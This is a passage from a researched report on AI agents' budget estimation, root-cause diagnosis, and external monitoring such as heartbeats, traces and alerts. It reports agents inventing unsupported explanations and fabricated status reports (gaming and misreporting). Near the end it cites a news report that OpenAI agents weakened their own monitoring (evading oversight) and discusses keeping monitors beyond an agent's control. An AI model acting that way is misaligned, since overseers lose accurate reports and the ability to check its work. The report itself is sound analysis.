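Such an experiment would need about 385 independent runs in each of its two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level. Pairing runs on the same tasks could reduce that number.

### Quitting early and overspending

An agent deciding whether to continue has to compare the space it has left with the space the job still needs. A countdown corrects only its estimate of the space left, which can keep it from quitting a job it had room to finish. The agent may still underestimate how much space the job needs, as the models in BAGEN usually did, and start work it doesn't have room to finish.

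Correcting one estimate can make a decision worse. Suppose an agent has 50,000 tokens left but believes it has 30,000, and it continues only if it expects to finish the job within its remaining budget.

| Tokens the job needs | Agent's estimate of the need | Decision without a countdown | Decision with an accurate countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 35,000 | stops, though it could have finished | continues and finishes |
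| 60,000 | 40,000 | stops, and avoids running out | continues and runs out |

In the second case, the agent's two errors had cancelled out. The countdown removed one and left the other, so the agent overspent. A prompt that tells the agent it has ample context has the same effect as raising its estimate of the space left. It will prevent some early quitting but cause more runs to hit the limit.

A developer therefore needs to know which error an agent makes before choosing a remedy. An agent that quits with half its context window free may need a corrected count, reassurance that it has room left, or no count at all. One that regularly runs out needs better forecasts, a larger reserve or a firm cap. If an agent makes both errors, showing it a countdown is safer when the harness can compact the context or resume the job from saved work, because running out then does less harm.

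### Elapsed time

When the budget is time, the second error tends to be in the opposite direction. The models in AgentTime usually overestimated how long their own jobs would take, so a model with an accurate clock could still give up too soon. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's typical job would have fit within a ten-minute limit, but its typical forecast would have exceeded it.

How the agent gets the time also matters, because a clock only helps if the agent checks it. A harness could add the elapsed time to every tool result, as Anthropic's context awareness does with tokens, but this would not help during long reasoning between tool calls, like Claude Fable 5.1's on the 75-second question. A countdown that updates during reasoning, like the one in task budgets, would come closer to solving this.

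*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* found that a model given timestamps may still fail to use them properly. A more explicit note might help, such as one that gives the age of a share price as an hour and includes an instruction to look it up again before trading. As with token counts, an experiment would have to test the timestamp and the instruction separately to find out which one helped.

Models also respond differently to the same kind of display, as GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 did to the clock in AgentTime. The clock evidently did not make Fable 5.1 rush, although Anthropic had seen token countdowns make the earlier Fable 5 cut work short. A display that helps one model may therefore not help another, and a model may not treat minutes as it treats tokens.

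## Can agents find the cause of a problem from partial evidence?

When a job slows down or starts to fail, an agent may have thousands of readings to choose from, but none of them shows the cause directly. The agent has to infer it from the symptoms, using telemetry that records only part of what happened. In tests published in 2026, capable agents found the right cause in about half to nearly nine tenths of cases, depending on the test, and some of their correct answers were guesses. In most of these tests, agents diagnose other systems, such as online shops, but an agent needs the same skill when something its own work depends on breaks.

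### Plausible but wrong conclusions

Elastic, which sells search and monitoring software, describes an agent that traced a failure correctly and then made up a reason for it. The account is a demonstration of Elastic's own product, and the incident, dated 26 July 2026, took place in a system of four small services. The checkout service got prices from a pricing service, which got exchange rates from an exchange-rate service. The exchange-rate service began rejecting about a third of its requests because its stored rates were too old, and customers saw checkout errors. In the same minute, a new release of the checkout service went live and an unrelated search service began timing out.

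Elastic told its standard agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, about the release and the search timeouts. The agent correctly traced the errors to the exchange-rate service and treated the timeouts as a separate problem. But it suggested that the release had triggered the failure, and in three runs it proposed three different mechanisms: a restart that lost the stored rates, a new path through the code, and code that no longer tolerated old data. The telemetry supported none of them. The agent's only evidence for blaming the release was that it fell in the same minute as the first errors.

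The agent could have compared the old and new releases of the checkout service, since both were serving customers. The new one failed on 27.2% of requests and the old one on 28.2%, with about 3,700 requests each. Chance alone would often produce a gap that small, and a faulty new release should have failed more often than the old one. The agent also misreported the failure rate as about 38% because it divided 2,043 failures by 5,331 successes. Dividing by all 7,374 requests gives 27.7%.

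Comparing the two releases doesn't explain when the errors began. The exchange-rate service was supposed to refuse rates more than 900 seconds old, but the stored rates were already 1,127 seconds old at the first error. If requests were arriving all along, the refusals should have started almost four minutes earlier. A lower age limit introduced at about the time of the release would explain the delay, and in one run the agent suggested that the release had lowered the limit. Comparing the releases would not reveal a change to a shared setting, because it would affect both equally. The agent had no evidence for its suggestion, but the published data do not rule it out.

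Agents can also blame the wrong component. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how several methods handled one failure in a demonstration shop built from small programs that call one another. A configuration fault left the inventory service with no running copies, so the shopping-cart service's calls to it failed. The cart service logged hundreds of errors although it was working properly, while the inventory service logged none because requests no longer reached it.

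| Method | What it examined | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
| FoA, an agent that follows written procedures | the steps of a general procedure, which never reads logs | cart was at fault |
| mABC, a team of agents that follows the chain of calls | the calls each service received | cart was at fault |
| NSigma and BARO, two statistical formulas | the metrics that had risen most | missed inventory, whose request count had fallen |
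| One-shot, a single call to a model | a prepared package of evidence, in which refused connections rose from 43 log lines to 609 | inventory was at fault |
| SQL agent, which queries the data itself | cart's logs, then inventory's request count | inventory was at fault |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | every metric before and during the failure, then the logs around its start | inventory was at fault |

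All the methods that use a language model ran GPT-6 Luna, so the model can't explain the difference. FoA and mABC identified the cart service as the cause because it was failing. Either of two checks would have corrected them. The cart service's logs showed the address that had refused its connections, and the inventory service's request count had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to zero.

The comparison is a little unfair to FoA, whose designers expected the alert to state the fault type so the program could choose a suitable procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the type because it would have revealed the answer.

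### How much a symptom reveals

Both wrong diagnoses relied on a symptom that several faults could have produced. Bayes' rule shows how little such a symptom is worth. For two possible causes, A and B,

new odds of A to B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true) / (probability of the evidence if B is true)

Suppose an agent investigating the checkout errors considers only two causes, a bad release and stale exchange rates. It starts by thinking a bad release is three times as likely, because releases often break things. A bad release would cause checkout errors 95% of the time, and stale rates would cause them 90% of the time. When the agent sees the errors, the odds become 3 × 0.95/0.90 = 3.17, so the probability that the release is to blame rises from 75% to 76%.

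The agent then compares the two releases and finds that they fail at nearly the same rate. Suppose this would happen only 2% of the time if the new release were at fault, but 90% of the time if the exchange rates were. The odds that the release is to blame fall to 3.17 × 0.02/0.90 = 0.07, so the probability drops from 76% to 7%. These probabilities are invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. A check is useful to the extent that the two causes would produce different results.

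Reading more of the same symptom can mislead the agent. The checkout errors all follow from one fault, so together they should count roughly once. If the agent treated 100 of them as separate pieces of evidence, it would multiply the odds of the wrong cause by 0.95/0.90 a hundred times, a factor of about 220. That would leave it more than 99% sure of the wrong cause.

Sometimes no check can tell the possible causes apart. Elastic notes that its comparison works only while both releases are running. If the shop had switched every customer to the new release at once, the telemetry might not have shown which of the two causes was responsible. Similarly, a single memory meter can't show which of two processes is leaking.

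### Knowing how a system tends to fail

*OpenRCA* was the first widely used test of root-cause analysis with language models. It contains 335 failures from three enterprise systems and more than 68 gigabytes of metrics, logs and traces, according to Microsoft's project page, *OpenRCA* (2025). Depending on the task, the agent has to name the faulty component, the type of fault, the time it began, or a combination of these. In Xu, Zhang and colleagues' *OpenRCA* (2025), the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved only 11.34% of the cases. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* page lists a score of 34.9% for the much newer Claude Opus 4.6, the only model it includes.

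The amount of data is part of the difficulty. Half an hour of telemetry from these systems takes up about 2 gigabytes, far more than fits in a context window, so an agent has to choose what to extract before it can reason about it. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that the original *OpenRCA* agent often left files unexamined and tended to settle on the first unusual reading it found.

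Gopal and Krishnan wanted to know whether agents fail because they lack a good procedure or because they don't know how a particular system tends to fail. They extracted the unusual readings in advance and gave the same ones to every version of an agent running GPT-5.2. Some versions also received rules about which patterns point to which fault. The table gives results for 78 failures in one installation of an online marketplace.

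| Rules given to the agent | Failures solved (of 78) |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Written from the names of the faults and metrics alone | 15 |
| Written with a coding assistant after inspecting a sample of failures | 19 |
| Extracted automatically from failures in a second installation | 28 |

To produce the last set of rules, Gopal and Krishnan told an agent the true cause of each failure in the second installation. The agent looked for a chain of evidence leading to that cause and compared it with the original agent's reasoning. Another agent turned these comparisons into rules, and each rule had to cite a specific reading or log entry. The two installations have the same layout and the same types of fault, so the result does not show that the rules would help on an unfamiliar system. The method also requires past failures with known causes.

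Gopal and Krishnan report a similar result on *OpenRCA*, where a system called RCAFlow scored between 34 and 47% on the benchmark's three parts with a file of fault-handling rules, and between 10 and 16% without it. Ouyang and colleagues found with TokenCast that forecasts of token use also depend on experience with similar jobs.

The procedure was less useful. It told the agent to list every unusual reading, group the readings by time and component, analyse each group, select a cause and review the choice. When Gopal and Krishnan removed it, the agent without rules solved 22 failures instead of 11. Removing only the instruction to prefer the earliest anomaly gave a net gain of eight solved failures. The earliest anomaly may be an unrelated fluctuation rather than the cause, and readings taken a minute apart can make a cause and its effect look simultaneous. After correction for the number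 of comparisons, the gains from dropping the procedure were not statistically significant, unlike the gain from the extracted rules.

Gopal and Krishnan also sorted the agent's errors into those where the evidence was present but the agent reasoned badly, and those where no available source contained the signal. Two engineers who keep online services running agreed with the classification. The researchers acknowledge that this method undercounts cases of missing evidence. An agent that already has the answer can often construct a path to it that the evidence alone would not have singled out.

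### Choosing what to examine

Bi and colleagues compared 15 methods on RCAtlas, their benchmark of 90 failure cases from eight public datasets. The root cause in each case is a service, a pod (a running copy of a service) or a node (the machine that pods run on). A method solves a case if its first answer is a true root cause. The table shows the share of cases each method solved. For methods that use a model, the share is averaged over up to three mid-tier models.

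| Method | All cases | Services | Pods | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.2% | 81.4% | 72.5% | 63.6% |
| SQL agent | 72.8% | 79.7% | 63.9% | 52.5% |
| One-shot | 65.3% | 72.5% | 52.8% | 49.5% |
| FoA | 53.3% | 66.7% | 28.3% | 27.3% |
| NSigma | 38.9% | 33.9% | 55.0% | 36.4% |
| Random choice | 5.5% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.8% |

FoA was the best of five published agents designed for this work, and NSigma was the best method without a language model. Stronger models did even better. Codex, using GPT-6.1 Sol at a high reasoning setting, solved 88.9% of the cases.

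These scores cover only failures that left evidence in the telemetry. Bi and colleagues screened 542 failures and excluded 56 because neither a model nor an automatic check could find any sign of the fault. They excluded others because the data were incomplete or the period before the fault already contained problems. Real incidents aren't screened this way, so an agent on duty would probably solve a smaller share of them.

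The general-purpose agents could choose what to read next, whereas the specialised agents' programs fixed between a tenth and all of their model calls in advance. Bi and colleagues think this explains the gap, because a fixed procedure can skip the decisive reading, as FoA did in the inventory case. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the fixed steps from a specialised agent. They also had to rebuild FoA from its published description, because its developers had not released the code.

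*EviRCA* (2026) takes the opposite position, arguing that letting a model explore raw telemetry is costly and unstable, so ordinary code should extract the evidence and the model should only reason about it. Bi and colleagues did not run *EviRCA*, but their One-shot method works on the same principle and gives some idea of the trade-off. One-shot makes one model call per case. With GPT-6 Luna, it solved 60% of cases, compared with about 69% for Codex and the SQL agent. It failed all three attempts on 26% of cases, compared with 14 to 16% for the other two. Another attempt doesn't help if the prepared evidence leaves out the important reading.

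To find the cause of a problem, an agent must collect the right data and recognise the fault in it. With Codex, the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol examined 12% of the components in a typical case and Luna examined 16%, yet Sol solved 18 percentage points more cases. With the SQL agent, Sol's lead was 14 points. Sol queried the faulty component in only two to five more cases per hundred than Luna did, so most of its advantage came from recognising the fault once it had the data. This is good evidence that agents are limited by their judgement as well as their instruments. Letting the same model reason for longer made it examine more components but improved accuracy by only two to four points.

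Sol was also more consistent than Luna. With Codex and the SQL agent, Luna got mixed results across its three attempts on about a third of the cases, compared with 7 to 8% for Sol. Disagreement between attempts can be a useful warning. For example, Elastic's agent named the same origin in every run but gave a different mechanism each time, and it had made up the mechanism. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since an agent can repeat the same mistake.

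### Naming the cause and nothing else

Some tests lower an agent's score for naming components that didn't cause the problem. In ITBench-AA, an agent receives a recorded incident from Kubernetes, software that runs programs across many machines, and must name the smallest set of components responsible. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), which introduced the test, describes 59 tasks that each model attempts three times. An attempt that misses any true cause scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the share of named components that are true causes, so an agent that names the one true cause and two other components scores 1/3.

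When ITBench-AA came out in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2%, then Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. These scores are much lower than those on RCAtlas, but RCAtlas checks only an agent's first answer, so wrong answers after it don't lower the score.

Longer investigations did not produce better answers on ITBench-AA either. In the May results, GPT-5.5 took 31 turns per task on average and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 turns and scored 30%. Models that investigated longer tended to also list in their answers symptoms that occurred alongside the fault, or the tool the testers had used to cause it.

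The second of these is a debatable error. If a test tool blocks a service's network traffic, an agent that names the tool has found something real that an engineer would want to know about. The scoring counts that answer as a false positive because the answer key lists only the component the tool affected. Bi and colleagues avoided this problem by removing all traces of such tools from their data.

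Benchmark scores also depend on which systems and faults the test includes. Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) point out in *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* that a method with the best combined score may owe its lead to only some of the systems tested. NSigma, for example, beat FoA on pods by 27 percentage points, although FoA was well ahead overall. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), many older benchmarks were so simple that they may have made methods look better than they were.

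In another respect, recorded incidents may be harder to diagnose than live ones, because an agent reading a recording can't pause a process or resend a request to see what changes.

There is less information about how agents perform on live systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use agents, estimates that between 1 August and 18 October the company's agents succeeded without human help on 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run for problems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The estimate was 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

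The 79% figure is encouraging for agents that monitor long jobs, because a training run produces the same kind of telemetry as other software. But noticing that a run has gone wrong is easier than explaining why, and the figure doesn't separate the two. Researchers also choose which jobs agents get, and they may keep the difficult ones for themselves.

### Right answers without the evidence

An agent can name the right cause without having established it. If most recent failures came from one unreliable component, an agent that always blamed that component would often be right. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) argues that tests which grade only the final answer miss this, because they don't check how the agent reached that answer or whether the agent understood how the fault spread.

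In *DataTrace*, Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026) built a test that grades the answer and the evidence separately. They introduced known faults into 83 working data systems, so they could derive both the true cause and the path from it to the symptom without human labeling. Most of the faults raise no error, so the agent usually can't read the cause from an error message.

In their main example, a sales dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million. The exchange-rate table is supplying the previous day's rates, which distort the payments table, then the revenue table and finally the dashboard. Kwok and colleagues also planted two false leads, one of which is a report from a user who blames the dashboard. To earn full credit, the agent must name the exchange-rate table and must also have inspected enough of the path:

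evidence coverage = (items on the path that the agent inspected) / (all items on the path)

The path here has three items: the tables for exchange rates, payments and revenue. An agent that inspects all three has a coverage of 1. An agent that inspects only one and then guesses correctly has a coverage of 1/3, and the test marks its answer as unsupported because that coverage is below 1/2.

On average, seven proprietary models named the right cause in 48% of cases, and 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported. Roughly 39% of all diagnoses were therefore both correct and supported. The rate of unsupported answers varied with the type of fault and the distance between the cause and the symptom. Agents also tended to ignore some informative sources, such as query plans, which show the planned steps for carrying out a database request.

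Coverage is an imperfect measure of whether an agent used the evidence. An agent may open the right table, overlook the fault and still guess correctly. It may also reach the answer by a different valid path and get too little credit from the grader. The 18% could therefore be too low or too high.

The measure was still useful for training. Kwok and colleagues trained a model on investigations that reached the correct diagnosis with enough evidence, then tested it on separate cases. Its accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the share of its correct answers that had enough evidence rose from 83.7% to 94.6%. Correct diagnoses with enough evidence therefore rose from about 24% to 35% of all cases. After training, nearly two thirds of the model's diagnoses were still wrong.

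### Checking claims against evidence

Developers can also use the prompt to ask for evidence. For long runs with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic recommends telling the model to check each claim in a progress report against a tool result from the same session, and to say when it has not verified something. Anthropic says this nearly eliminated fabricated status reports in its tests, even on tasks designed to provoke them. It gives no figures for how common such reports were before or after the change.

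The instruction should work best against claims with no tool result behind them. It would catch an agent that reports passing tests it never ran, and it should also have caught the mechanisms that Elastic's agent made up, since no tool had returned anything about a restart or a new code path. It would be less effective against a wrong inference from a real result. The agent arrived at the 38% failure rate by dividing two correct counts wrongly. An agent that believes a process has stopped because the stop command succeeded also has a real tool result to cite.

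Anthropic also says that separate checking agents, which start without the history of the work, tend to do better than a model criticising itself. But a separate checker still needs good evidence. The separate judges in Kaddour and colleagues' study could not run the tests and were overconfident.

Elastic gave its agent three ready-made queries to make the right evidence easier to obtain. One compares the failure rates of two releases, another counts the services that fail together in the same customer requests, and the third returns error records with identifiers that a person can look up. Elastic instructed the agent to list at least three possible causes, including the one an engineer would suspect first, and to decide what observation would disprove each. The agent then had to run the query that could produce that observation, cite a source for every number, and list whatever the data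 could not settle.

With this set-up, the agent investigated the same incident in 72 seconds, using 11 tool calls. It ruled out the release as the cause because both versions failed at the same rate. It ruled out the search service because none of the 1,324 requests in which search failed were among the 2,043 in which checkout failed. It also reported that the telemetry did not show why the exchange rates had stopped updating, whereas the standard agent had made up an explanation.

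The queries seem to have mattered more than the instructions. When Elastic kept the queries but replaced the instructions with one general sentence, the agent still ruled out the release and the search service every time. This is only weak evidence that agents need better instruments, because the people who wrote the queries already knew the answer and tested them on one incident.

The agent also ruled out a database failure on insufficient evidence, although it cited a query that a person could check. It found no database errors in the checkout logs, but that query returns at most the five most recent errors each time, so it could easily miss database errors that were rare or came early.

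Evidence matters most when the agent is about to change something. In its guidance for Fable 5, Anthropic instructs the model to check that the evidence supports the specific action before it restarts a program, deletes anything or edits a configuration. Anthropic also warns that a signal resembling a known failure "may have a different cause". It doesn't report how well this instruction works.

How sure the agent needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose deleting a folder saves an hour if the folder is causing the problem and destroys ten hours of work if it isn't. The agent should delete it only if it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure. If it is 76% sure, it should first look for a check that can distinguish between the possible causes. A restart that saves an hour if it works and wastes two minutes if it fails is worth trying if the chance of success is above 2/62,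 or about 3%.

That calculation makes restarting look safer than it is, because a restart can also destroy evidence. Restarting a process that is leaking memory removes the symptom by freeing the memory, but it also erases its contents, which might have shown what was filling it. An agent that first saves a copy of the relevant readings can restart the process and still investigate the cause.

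## Which monitoring shows operators a resource problem in time?

An agent may not notice that it is running short of a resource, and when it does, it may misidentify the cause. Operators therefore need measurements that the harness, the model provider and the machine record independently of the agent. A warning has to reach operators while they can still free space, raise a limit or stop the run.

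### What to measure from outside the agent

Uptime and error rates reveal little about how an agent is doing. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes a sales and marketing agent at Port of Context, a group that works on agent tooling. The agent kept failing partway through its run, which looked from outside like an unreliable tool or a weak model. Someone found the cause only by counting tokens. The agent was loading so much raw text that it hit the provider's rate limit (a cap on use per minute) after it had used most of its budget.

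| Signal | Problem it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Context fill | compaction or a failed request is near | accuracy may decline long before the window is full |
| Tokens per unit of progress | the agent is paying more for each result | some steps are simply harder than others |
| Identical tool calls in a row | a loop | an agent waiting for a job may check it repeatedly |
| Retries | an unreliable tool or service | the harness may retry without recording it |
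| Memory | a leak or an oversized test run | short peaks fall between readings |
| Disk | piles of logs, downloads or build files | one large download can look like a trend |
| Rate-limit refusals | too much text, or too many agents at once | another team may be using up a shared allowance |
| Time since last progress | a stalled or looping run | a long test run may be perfectly healthy |

Operators should track tokens used per unit of work, because total token use doesn't show progress. An agent that uses 300,000 tokens in an hour and repairs six tests has used 50,000 tokens per repaired test. If it then gets stuck, that number keeps growing. Operators have to choose a unit of progress that the harness can check independently, such as tests that newly pass or records that reach a database.

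A monitor that reads memory every 30 seconds has about a 7% chance of catching a two-second peak like those in the AgentCgroup study. It's better to record the highest value since the last reading, which Linux can track for a group of processes.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published advice from a team that had run agents in production for months. The team alerts on cost first, because a sudden rise almost always turned out to be a bug. It raises an alert when a session's cost exceeds some multiple of that agent's rolling average, but it doesn't specify the multiple. A low multiple would flag many healthy runs, since even repeated attempts at one task can differ twofold in token use. The team warns that a tight loop can exhaust a budget in seconds, before any alert arrives, so it relies on hard caps ahead of alerts.

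Operators can also have the right data but never add it up. Bob, an autonomous AI agent, gives an example from its own sessions in *When Your Agent Has a Health Problem It Doesn't Know About* (2026). It ran more than 200 sessions a day on several models. On one model, 21% of sessions timed out over a week and 34% over the latest day. The supervising program logged each timeout and started the next session, so the number of sessions looked normal. The event database held every timeout, but nothing had grouped them by model. An hourly check now does this and puts a warning in the next session's prompt. Bob doesn't report whether timeouts fell afterwards.

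### How a trace links model calls to tool calls

A trace consists of spans, each of which records one operation with its start and end times. Each span also records its own identifier and that of the span that started it, so software can arrange the spans in a tree. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry, lists names for an agent's spans in its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The name "invoke_agent" covers a run of the agent, "chat" covers a model call and "execute_tool" covers a tool call.

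Suppose a run takes 20 minutes and fails. A metric gives only the duration, but the trace might show that six model calls took ten seconds each and one test command took 19 minutes. The operator then knows to investigate the command, but not why it was slow. The CNCF team uses traces for debugging because metrics lack the necessary detail, but traces are too detailed for alerts, so it uses metrics for those. Software can also compute metrics from traces, as Google Cloud does for the number of model calls.

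Traces can mislead if spans start or end in the wrong place. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns about retries. If the provider refuses a request because of a rate limit and the harness waits and tries again, a span that covers only the successful attempt shows one fast call and hides both the rate-limit problem and the user's wait. A span should therefore cover the whole operation, including its retries.

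Token counts have a similar problem. Providers keep recently used input in a cache and charge less for reusing it. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input count, whereas Anthropic reports them separately. For a 100,000-token prompt with 90,000 tokens read from the cache, OpenAI reports 100,000 input tokens and Anthropic reports 10,000. If a chart copies both figures directly, identical calls appear to differ tenfold. OpenTelemetry's convention includes cached tokens, so Holloran adds Anthropic's separate counts together before sending them to the dashboard.

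The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there by 21 August. According to Holloran, they still had the status "Development" in early December, which means names can change. The name for the count of tokens written to the cache apparently has changed, since OpenTelemetry's older page calls it "cache_creation" and Holloran's post calls it "cache_write". Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望*, points out that a dashboard that filters on an old name can lose data without showing an error.

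Tools also complicate traces, because they often run in separate programs. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. A trace breaks at the boundary between programs unless the request carries the trace's identifiers across. The MCP version announced on 28 July 2026 standardizes how to do this. The request's metadata holds a "traceparent" field, which identifies the trace and the calling span, and two optional related fields. A single trace can then cover the agent's host program, the MCP server and whatever that server calls.

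Several toolkits already worked this way, but they all had to use the same field names. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal, a toolkit that added its own prefix to "traceparent" would break the trace. The standard specifies only the format, so a server that ignores the field will still leave a gap in the trace.

Connecting each new agent framework to this monitoring takes substantial engineering time, according to *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), so OpenTelemetry has tested whether agents could do much of the work. Operators can also observe programs from outside. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry released the first stable version of a tool that captures request rates, errors and delays from running Linux programs without changes to their source code. It can show that an agent's calls are slow, but request rates and delays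 don't show whether the calls achieve anything.

### An alert on time to exhaustion

Suppose an agent's machine has a 40 GB disk with 31 GB in use, and usage grows by 1.5 GB an hour. Then

time left = (capacity − amount used) / growth rate = (40 − 31) / 1.5 = 6 hours

The alert should fire when the time left falls below the time people need to respond. If someone usually sees an alert within an hour and needs two hours to clear space, the response takes three hours. At the current rate, the alert will fire three hours from now, when 35.5 GB are in use. In practice, the operator would add a margin. If nobody will look for eight hours overnight, the response takes ten hours, and the alert should have fired four hours ago, at 25 GB.

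The warning time a fixed threshold gives varies widely with how fast the disk fills. An alert set at 90% disk usage fires with 4 GB free, which leaves 2 hours 40 minutes at the present rate of 1.5 GB an hour. At 12 GB an hour it would leave 20 minutes, and at 0.05 GB an hour it would wake someone more than three days before the disk filled.

The estimated growth rate depends on the period over which it is measured. Suppose the agent downloads 2 GB in ten minutes, which leaves 7 GB free. Growth over those ten minutes is 12 GB an hour, which would fill the disk in 35 minutes. Growth over the past four hours is about 1.9 GB an hour, which would fill it in about 3.6 hours. The ten-minute measurement gives a false alarm if the download has finished. If the download continues at the same speed, the four-hour measurement greatly overestimates the time left. In that case no alert would help a team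 that needs three hours to respond, and an automatic limit on disk use would have to protect the machine.

The same formula works for a monthly budget but is less reliable for a context window, where the amount in use can rise or fall sharply in one step.

### Why most alerts can be false

A monitor that is usually right about each run can still produce mostly false alerts if faults are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 daily runs develop a resource fault, and the monitor catches 90% of faulty runs but wrongly flags 5% of healthy ones. It would produce about 9 correct alerts and 50 false ones a day.

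| | Faulty runs (10) | Healthy runs (990) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | about 50 |
| No alert | 1 | about 940 |

Only 9 of the 59 daily alerts are real, so about 85% are false. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, the team spends nearly ten hours a day checking all 59. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the false alerts from 50 to 5, and nearly two thirds of the remaining alerts would be real. Catching every fault would add only one true alert a day, so the operator should reduce false alarms first.

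Each additional check makes a false alarm more likely during a run. A monitor that checks an eight-hour run every five minutes makes 96 checks. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, about 9% of healthy runs will trigger at least one.

Requiring two signals to agree reduces false alarms. If two independent monitors each had the original error rates, both would flag about 8 of the 10 faults and only 2 or 3 healthy runs. Real signals are seldom independent, though. A long but healthy job uses more tokens and makes more tool calls, so it can trigger both monitors.

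*When a True Alert Is Still the Wrong Page* (Cai, 2026) describes an alert that was correct but not worth sending. The number of rows in an agent's store of past sessions had passed a limit set when rows were larger. The store was still small, response times were acceptable, and a trial run of the cleanup script found little to remove. Running the script for real could have damaged active sessions and caused an incident. Cai now records a high row count but sends an alert only if size, delay or a backlog of removable data also indicates a problem, or if the count is extreme. This is one engineer's experience, and Cai doesn't report how many alerts the change prevented or whether it hid any real faults.

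### Heartbeats

A threshold alert needs a number to compare with its threshold. If a machine crashes or loses its network connection, the numbers stop, and in many setups no alert fires. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) notes that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. Honeycomb treats the gap as a signal and charts each service's event volume to show when the data stopped.

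A heartbeat helps operators tell whether a silent agent has crashed. The agent sends a short message at regular intervals, and a separate program raises an alarm when the messages stop. If a message is due every minute and the alarm waits for three to go missing, the operator learns of a crash in about three minutes, and one lost message causes no alarm. The separate program should run on another machine, because a full disk can stop both the agent and its logging software, and may also stop a monitor that uses the same disk.

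A heartbeat shows only that the code sending it is running. If the harness sends heartbeats on a timer, they will continue even when the agent is stuck in a loop. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) likewise concludes that heartbeats are insufficient for failures that commonly occur in the field. One remedy is to include the time of the last verified progress in each heartbeat. The operator then needs two alarms, one with a short timeout for missing heartbeats and one with a longer timeout for runs that are still active but making no progress. The longer timeout has to exceed the duration of the slowest normal tool call, or the alarm will go off during every long test run.

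Partial losses are harder to notice. In OpenTelemetry's example, events pass through a service and a processing stage into storage, and one of the transfers silently drops some of them. Every service is up, so no heartbeat would reveal the loss. Few errors appear either, but anyone using the stored data is missing some events. Comparing the number of events that enter with the number that reach storage would expose the loss.

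### Keeping the monitor independent of the agent

An agent's own report is a poor basis for an alert because the agent may be wrong about what the monitor is meant to check. In Anthropic's example, an agent tells a customer it has booked a flight, and the test is whether a reservation exists in the database. AAIF likewise recommends building the summary of a run from its trace and event log instead of asking the model what it did.

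The harness can also be wrong. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) tested LangGraph, a framework for building agents, on 19 scenarios with tool failures. In three of them, the program skipped a step, logged no warning and finished as if everything had worked. Only checking the finished work against the task would have revealed the skipped step.

The agent should also be unable to change the monitor. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened its internal monitoring while carrying out tasks. An operator can reduce this risk by running the agent under an account that can add telemetry but can't edit or delete it, and by keeping alert rules and heartbeat settings under another account. If an agent then removes the monitoring code from its own program, the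 heartbeat stops and the alarm sounds.

Monitors that can make changes can also do harm. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes an audit program in an agent system that caused three incidents by repairing problems it found. The developers then restricted it by default to listing the changes it would make. Their newer monitor can only read, and part of it must quote evidence word for word from the agent's output before reporting a fault.

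### Gray failure

Some faults harm users without triggering any monitor. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Gray Failure*, drawing on experience with large cloud systems. In a gray failure, applications that depend on a partly broken component detect the fault, but the system's failure detectors don't. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a server that answers every health check while one processor core is faulty or its memory is overloaded. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) describes a service that responds well to probes inside the data centre while an overwhelmed firewall blocks its users.

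Huang and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap between what detectors measure and what applications experience. For an agent, that means testing what its users receive, for example by giving it a small job with a known answer every hour. Agents add a difficulty that *Mechanizing the User's Eye* calls failing plausibly. A broken agent can write a fluent report that looks just like a working agent's output, so a monitor that checks only whether the report arrived will miss the failure.

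A fault in Claude Code in spring 2026 fits the description of a gray failure well. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a postmortem from that April, traces a month of complaints to three changes. The most relevant one shipped on 26 March. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the session, which gives the model a record of why it made each edit and tool call. The change was supposed to make resuming a session cheaper by deleting old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Instead, the program deleted it on every later turn and kept only the most recent block.

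The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Each deletion also caused a mismatch between the prompt and the provider's cache, which made requests cost more. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

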